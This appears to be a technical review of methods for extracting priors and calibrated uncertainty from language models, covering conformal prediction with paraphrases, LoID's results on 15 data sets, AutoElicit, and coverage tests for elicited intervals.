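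Dixon also measured how much of the error appears as variation between repeated answers. On 100 new scenarios, five repeats of the same prompt gave slightly different estimates. The squared error of the calibrated estimates is exactly the sum of the variation among the repeats and the squared distance of their average from the truth. Variation accounted for 1.8% of the error in one model and 0.7% in the other. The repeats used identical wording, so these percentages don't apply to paraphrases, but they show that repeating a prompt can leave most of the error undetected.

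### A guarantee based on known answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, rather than a probability for a single answer. It requires calibration questions whose right answers are known.

Suppose a researcher has nine such questions and wants the set to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The model's probabilities for the nine right answers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The researcher multiplies 80% by 10 (one more than the number of questions), which gives 8, and uses the eighth-highest probability, 0.30, as the threshold. For a new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the options have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

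The method works because the new question is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the questions are ranked by the probability of their right answers, and in eight of those places its probability is at least as high as the threshold. This requires the ten questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as when the researcher draws them all at random from the same source. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a poor model still reaches the target rate, but with larger sets.

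The guarantee is an average over questions. A method with a 90% guarantee can be right 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, so when a set contains a single answer, that answer doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, added paraphrases to this method. They wrote six paraphrases of each multiple-choice question and passed each one through a language model. They used a small classifier to compute a probability for each option from the model's activations, then averaged these probabilities over the paraphrases. Each data set had 10,000 questions with known answers, of which they used 40% to train the classifier, 30% to set the threshold and 30% for testing. The method therefore needs labelled questions before use, both to train the classifier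 and to set the threshold.

The guarantee needs only ordinary exchangeability if the calibration and test questions are both original or both reworded in the same way. Rewording only the test questions, as users might do in practice, breaks exchangeability. The guarantee then also requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase produce the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. The researchers acknowledge that their paraphrasing may not satisfy this exactly. They prove that the rate can then be off by up to the number of paraphrases times the average mismatch between the two distributions. With six paraphrases and a mismatch of 0.02, a 90% guarantee could fall to 78%.

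They tested this harder case with Qwen3-8B on five data sets. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", and the target was 90%.

| Source of the probabilities | Wordings averaged | Sets containing the right answer | Average set size | Options that change when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's own outputs | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
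| Classifier trained on original questions | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier also trained on paraphrases | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier also trained on paraphrases | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Nearly all of the reduction in set size came from the trained classifier. Averaging its probabilities over six wordings made the sets only slightly smaller but more stable. Averaging the model's own probabilities missed the target and made the sets less stable. When the calibration and test questions had the same kind of wording, this averaging reached 89.7% to 91.3%, so the mismatch in wording caused the shortfall. Xin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for learning from labelled answers and only modest evidence for averaging over paraphrases.

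### Ranking, averaging and probabilities

Disagreement between phrasings has the best support as a way to find doubtful answers. When Kissling and colleagues discarded gemma-7b answers with an average confidence below 0.1, they lost less than 30% of the facts, and accuracy on the rest rose by about 15 percentage points. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that varying the prompt is useful, but not enough to make SPUQ, a method based on it, better than the other methods that compare several answers. In a paired probe, a feature whose score changes sign between templates is worth rechecking.

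None of these experiments tested LoID's measure, the paraphrase spread. A researcher could test it on a few hundred effects whose direction is well established, ranking them first by the size of the average score and then by that size divided by the spread. If the second ranking were no better than the first at separating right directions from wrong ones, the spread would add nothing to the average.

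Averaging over paraphrases is also fairly well supported as a way to get a steadier estimate of confidence, but not as a way to get better answers. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that taking the most common result across wordings changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +3.8 percentage points. They also asked seven models to write paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six gave more right answers, but some of them had simply attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

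The evidence is weakest for turning the spread into a probability. The average confidence measure was close to calibrated on some models without being fitted to known answers, but it depends on each answer's probability as well as on how many templates agree. Dixon's corrected probabilities and the conformal guarantee both needed known answers from the same kind of problem. For a paired probe, those answers would be effects that researchers have already measured, which tend to be better known than the effects for which a researcher needs a prior. A language model's training data probably covers them more thoroughly too, so a correction fitted to them could leave the model overconfident about the less familiar ones.

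## Do the extracted beliefs improve predictions on real data?

LoID's developers, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, tested its priors by their effect on predictions, without first checking them against effects of known size. The later version of their paper uses 15 data sets. Ten have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has a stroke, and five have a numerical outcome, such as the strength of concrete.

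### Training on part of a population

For each data set, the researchers kept a representative sample for testing and removed part of the population from the training data. For example, they dropped everyone over 31 from the credit data. They kept only the hours up to 6 a.m. in the bicycle-hire data, and only air temperatures up to 13.51°C in the power plant data. (For concrete strength and airfoil noise, the paper's descriptions of the training data contradict each other.)

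A regression without a prior shows how badly the incomplete data mislead, and a regression on complete data shows what the features can predict at best. The main measure is the share of this gap that a prior recovers:

gap recovered = (result with the prior − result without it) / (result with complete data − result without a prior)

In the paper's first version, the AUC on blood donation was 0.58 without a prior, 0.67 with LoID and 0.75 with complete data, so LoID closed about half of the gap.

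The simplest baseline is a standard Normal prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. It pulls coefficients towards zero and uses no knowledge of the subject.

In *AutoElicit*, another rival method, a language model writes out the priors. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) had a model rephrase two instructions ten times each and combined the results into 100 prompts. They then mixed the 100 resulting distributions for each coefficient into one prior. They tested the method on detecting urinary tract infections, using a private set of home-sensor data with 371 labelled days from 78 people with dementia. With these priors, the regression reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard Normal prior.

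Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) introduced LLMProcesses in *LLM Processes*. In this method, a language model reads example rows as text and predicts the number for a new case, without a regression. They usually sampled 50 answers and took the median. In the first LoID paper, LLMProcesses did worse than a regression without a prior on eight of ten data sets. Its AUC for credit was 0.30. Reversing every prediction would raise that to 0.70, so the model may have confused good credit with bad.

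### Results on 15 data sets

The table compares LoID with the standard Normal prior and with a crude baseline that sets each feature's coefficient to its correlation with the outcome in the training data. Higher AUC and lower mean squared error are better.

| Data set | Measure | LoID | Standard Normal prior | Training correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | AUC | 0.696 | 0.567 | 0.566 |
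| Income | AUC | 0.745 | 0.510 | 0.529 |
| Cervical cancer | AUC | 0.681 | 0.448 | 0.450 |
| Kidney disease | AUC | 0.901 | 0.715 | 0.575 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.906 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Stroke | AUC | 0.694 | 0.618 | 0.554 |
| Heart failure | AUC | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Bank marketing | AUC | 0.652 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| Blood donation | AUC | 0.663 | 0.572 | 0.574 |
| Credit | AUC | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.376 |
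| Concrete strength | Squared error | 120.59 | 165.72 | 2,292.2 |
| Crime | Squared error | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Airfoil noise | Squared error | 40.51 | 51.11 | 51.4 |
| Power plant output | Squared error | 509.92 | 23.55 | 60.1 |
| Bicycle hire | Squared error | 78,351 | 71,890 | 69,969 |

LoID beat the regression without a prior on 13 of the 15 data sets, the standard Normal prior on 12, and AutoElicit on 11. The paper reports that LoID recovered 42% of the gap on average, compared with 18% for the standard Normal prior. These gains are substantial, especially on the medical data.

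The 42% average is too high because it counts losses as zero. LoID scored −131% on bank marketing, meaning it harmed predictions more than the missing data had, and −1% on bicycle hire. Including these losses lowers the average to about a third. The first version's 59% average did subtract a loss, so it isn't comparable with the 42%.

Percentages of a gap can also mislead when the gap is small. In the first version, a rise in AUC from 0.81 to 0.84 on diabetes counted as 99% of the gap, while a rise from 0.51 to 0.72 on bank marketing counted as 56%.

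The bank data gave opposite results in the two versions. In the first, the researchers selected the training data by call length, and LoID's priors were wider because of the added constants. Either difference could matter, so the result for one data set depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the test.

### The direction of an effect and its size

LoID failed most clearly on the power plant data, where it recovered 1% of the gap, while the standard Normal prior recovered 99.5%. Their root mean squared errors were 22.6 and 4.9, respectively. The incomplete data were good enough to learn from with a weak prior to stabilize the regression. LoID's priors had plausible directions, but they were the wrong size and too narrow for the data to correct.

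An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose that each standard deviation of air temperature lowers a plant's output by 15 units, and the data alone estimate this correctly with a standard error of 0.3. The language model favours "negative" by 20 to 1 on every template, so the belief strength is −3.0, and the spread is only 0.1. The weighted average given earlier then produces these coefficients:

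| Prior | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoID | −3.0 | 0.1 | −4.2 |
| Standard Normal | 0 | 1 | −13.8 |

The language model's prediction of the direction is correct, and its high confidence is justified. The error comes from treating odds of 20 to 1, or log-odds of about 3, as an effect of 3 units. If the researcher recorded the output in kilowatts instead of megawatts, the correct coefficient would be 1,000 times larger, but the probe's scores would stay the same. The probe and the coefficient at least share the log-odds scale in logistic regression, but they share no scale when the outcome is numerical.

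AUC hides this problem in the yes-or-no data sets because it measures only ranking, so doubling every coefficient doesn't change it. Priors can therefore be far too large and still get a good AUC if their relative sizes are roughly right. Squared error penalizes wrong sizes directly. LoID beat the standard Normal prior on nine of the ten data sets scored by AUC, but on only three of the five scored by squared error. Five data sets are too few to prove the pattern, but it is what one would expect if LoID is better at estimating directions than sizes.

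Zou and Liu found the same weakness in priors that a language model writes out. They invented three problems from physics and economics and described each setting to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without giving the formula. The model got the sign of every relevant effect right and gave exactly zero for every irrelevant one. Its estimates correlated with the correct coefficients at 0.93 to 0.99, but their sizes were wrong.

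Rezaeimanesh and colleagues attribute the bank marketing failure to patterns specific to that data set. General knowledge is of little use in predicting who will respond to one bank's telephone campaign, and the language model's priors were close to zero. If the priors were also narrow, which consistent near-even scores would cause, they would have pulled the estimated effects toward zero even where the data supported larger ones. The data did contain useful information, since the training correlations alone reached an AUC of 0.770.

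Bicycle hire poses another difficulty because demand rises and falls over the day, so neither "positive" nor "negative" describes the effect of the hour. The training data also stop at 6 a.m.

### How much the prior means contribute

A prior can improve predictions just by keeping coefficients small. To test this, Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi ran a control in the first version that used a standard deviation of 0.45, close to LoID's usual value, but set every mean to zero. The average AUC over ten data sets was 0.76, against 0.80 with LoID's means. LoID did better on seven data sets, worse on two and the same on one.

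The means therefore seem to contain real information, although half of the total advantage came from one data set, on whether a room was occupied. Two of the ten data sets, both on diabetes, also appear to be the same data. The researchers split both by number of pregnancies, but the questionnaire they describe as the source of one doesn't record pregnancies.

The signs of the means are a bigger concern. Only 0% to 6% of LoID's priors had negative means, compared with 20% to 50% of AutoElicit's. The true effects can't be so one-sided, because the researchers turned categories such as marital status into separate yes-or-no features, and if some categories go with above-average incomes, others must go with below-average ones. The most likely explanation is a general preference for the word "positive", which the reversal correction described earlier could test for.

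A biased prior could still help where most features raise the outcome, as when the features are symptoms and the outcome is a disease. Comparing LoID with a baseline that gives every feature the same small positive mean would show how much of its advantage comes from distinguishing between features.

The comparison with AutoElicit also depends on the width of the priors. In the first version, AutoElicit's average standard deviation was below 0.13 on nine of the ten data sets, while LoID's was usually about 0.43. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi credit much of LoID's success to priors weak enough for the data to override. That explanation is sensible, but it attributes the wins to uncertainty that the researchers added through their constants.

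### What happens when the details change

In the later version, the average AUC was 0.714 with the paraphrase spread and 0.661 with entropy. Switching measures also changes how wide the priors are, so this difference doesn't show that the spread tracks uncertainty better. In the first version, where the researchers multiplied the entropy by a constant, the difference was only 0.01 on each of three data sets.

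The first version's tuning also supports this. The best multiplier for the spread was 4 for blood donation, 2 for heart disease and 1 for diabetes. If the spread measured uncertainty on the right scale, the same multiplier should work best for all three. But a wider or narrower prior can improve AUC for other reasons, such as how unrepresentative the training data are, so this evidence is only suggestive.

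The number of templates affected the results more than the method's logic suggests it should. Going from 10 templates to 15, all supposedly with the same meaning, lowered the AUC for stroke from 0.69 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The first version had found no significant effect of the number of templates on its three tuning data sets.

Changing the names of the features made much less difference. Replacing them with three different sets of synonyms changed the AUC by at most 0.012 on any of the first version's ten data sets. Adding a short description of each feature changed it by between −0.019 and +0.008. LoID is therefore fairly robust to changes in feature names, but less so to changes in the text around them, including the medical explanations mentioned earlier.

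The newer Gemma 3 was more confident than Gemma 2 and gave less accurate predictions, which is the most harmful combination for a prior. The difference was small on the first version's three tuning data sets, where Gemma 3 had an average AUC of 0.79 and Gemma 2 had 0.80. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.73 and GPT-2 averaged 0.71.

The researchers used four of the 15 data sets to choose the method's settings, so only the other 11 are a fresh test. Calling all 11 fresh slightly overstates it, since several had already appeared in the first version.

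### A stricter comparison for written priors

Zou and Liu tested language-model priors against stronger baselines, including priors centred on zero whose width is estimated from the data. These often predict better than a fixed standard Normal prior. On 18 public data sets with 20 training rows each, the model's written priors reduced the error relative to the best of these baselines by 1.7% to 7.4% on six data sets, increased it by 8.8% to 57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight.

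Their four main benchmarks were separate from these 18. The clearest gain among the four was on New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. The written prior reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the advantage was gone by 100 sales. When they hid the feature names, the models gave means at or near zero, so the information came from the names.

LoID may have an easier task in one respect, because its training data are unrepresentative as well as scarce, and a prior width chosen from such data might be wrong for the population. But its published comparisons are with standard Normal and similar fixed priors, so they don't show whether it would beat a well-tuned prior.

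Zou and Liu also found a partial remedy for bad priors. They kept the model's means but discarded its stated standard deviations, and instead estimated one prior width for all the coefficients from the data. On a test with random coefficients, where the model's means were bound to be wrong, this cut the harm relative to a standard Normal prior to about a quarter of what it had been. On the favourable data sets, it lost a little of the gain. The same adjustment might have prevented LoID's poor result on the power plant data, because a clear conflict between the prior and the data would have widened the prior.

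### Checking intervals against known values

Coverage is a direct test of whether a prior's width is right. A researcher takes quantities whose true values are known and uses the prior to compute a 95% interval for each. The researcher then calculates the percentage of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95%.

The intervals that models write usually miss the true value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning didn't reliably improve this coverage. In Zou and Liu's tests, coverage of the regression coefficients ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the model and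 the data set.

A method closer to LoID did much better. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) wanted to find surprising correlations in large collections of data, so they needed a prior for what a correlation should be. They gave GPT-4o the names and descriptions of two variables and asked for their correlation, a number from −1 to 1. They then read the token probabilities for each part of the number instead of accepting the model's answer. The probability of "−0.69", for example, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

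This gives a list of possible correlations with a probability for each. They turn the list into a smooth prior by placing a Normal curve on every value, weighting it by that value's probability, adding the curves and cutting off the sum at −1 and 1. Wider curves make the prior more uncertain. They chose a standard deviation of 0.4 because it gave the highest likelihood to 300 known correlations kept separate from the test data.

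For 2,096 other pairs of variables, the prior's most probable value had the right sign 78.8% of the time and was off by 0.26 on average. Its 95% intervals contained 89.2% of the true correlations. The last column of the table is the geometric mean of each prior's density at the true value, calculated from the paper's average log scores. It is higher when a prior is both accurate and suitably wide.

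| Prior | Coverage of 95% intervals | Density at the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation written by GPT-4o | 49.1% | 0.02 |
| Token probabilities, width from a standard formula | 59.9% | 0.18 |
| Token probabilities, width tuned on known correlations | 89.2% | 0.76 |
| All correlations equally likely | 92.3% | 0.50 |

Coverage isn't enough by itself. The prior in the bottom row, which treats all correlations as equally likely, has good coverage because its interval includes nearly all of them.

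The two middle rows use the same token probabilities and have the same sign accuracy, so the improvement comes from the tuned width. But the tuned intervals are very wide. Even if GPT-4o gave all its probability to a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would include zero, running from about −0.05 to 0.98. Coverage is still below 95%, perhaps because the researchers drew the tuning pairs at random but balanced the test pairs so that weak correlations, on which the model does worse, were equally common.

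The written standard deviations failed, apparently because they described the noise in a sample and left out the model's uncertainty about the true correlation. GPT-4o gave 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. When Gong and Castro Fernandez replaced the names of 50 pairs with random strings, it still gave 0.1 for 46 of them, although the strings contained no information about the pairs. When asked for the sample size behind its estimates, it gave 100 every time. With 100 observations and no true correlation, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

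They also checked whether the prior just repeats memorized correlations. For 84 pairs on which the model got the sign right, they described an imaginary world that reverses the relationship, such as one where powerful engines tend to explode, so drivers accelerate slowly. The prior's sign changed as it should in 95.2% of cases.

### The coverage test that LoID needs

Better predictions can't replace a test of this kind, because LoID's means could produce all of its gains even if its spreads were uninformative. A quick check would be to shuffle the spreads among the features, or give every feature the average spread, and rerun the regressions. If the predictions were just as good, the differences in spread would not be improving them.

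For a coverage test, a researcher could use large, representative data sets and treat the coefficients from a regression on all the data as the true values. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues already fit such regressions to find the best achievable result. These four features are invented:

| Feature | Belief strength | Spread | True coefficient | Error in standard deviations, if standard deviation = spread | Error in standard deviations, if variance = spread |
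|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| D | −0.70 | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A 95% interval contains the true value if the error is below 1.96 standard deviations. All four directions are right, but coverage is 50% if the spread is the standard deviation and 100% if it is the variance. The paper's notation could mean either, so the researcher would have to settle the definition before running the test.

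A real test would need a few hundred coefficients from many data sets. Even with 200 independent coefficients, chance would move the measured coverage by about 3 percentage points either way, and features from the same data set are not fully independent. The known coefficients also have standard errors, so the researcher should add the squared standard errors to the prior's variance when computing the intervals.

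Coverage also depends on how the true value is defined. Zou and Liu found that written priors tend to describe each feature's effect by itself, not with the other features held fixed. On California house-price data, this mismatch accounted for about 95% of the models' squared error, and explicit instructions didn't fix it. LoID's templates mention one feature at a time, so the researcher should measure coverage for both kinds of effect.

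Overall coverage could still look right even if the intervals are too narrow for some features and too wide for others. The researcher should group the features by spread and measure coverage in each group. If the typical error is the same in every group, the spread does not predict the error in belief strength, and a single interval width for all features would work just as well.

If errors grow with the spread but coverage is too low, the researcher can widen the intervals. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the stated interval, found the ratio that covered 95% of the known answers, and rescaled the other intervals accordingly. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The same calculation would give LoID's multiplier for the spread, which was chosen in the first version by its effect on AUC.
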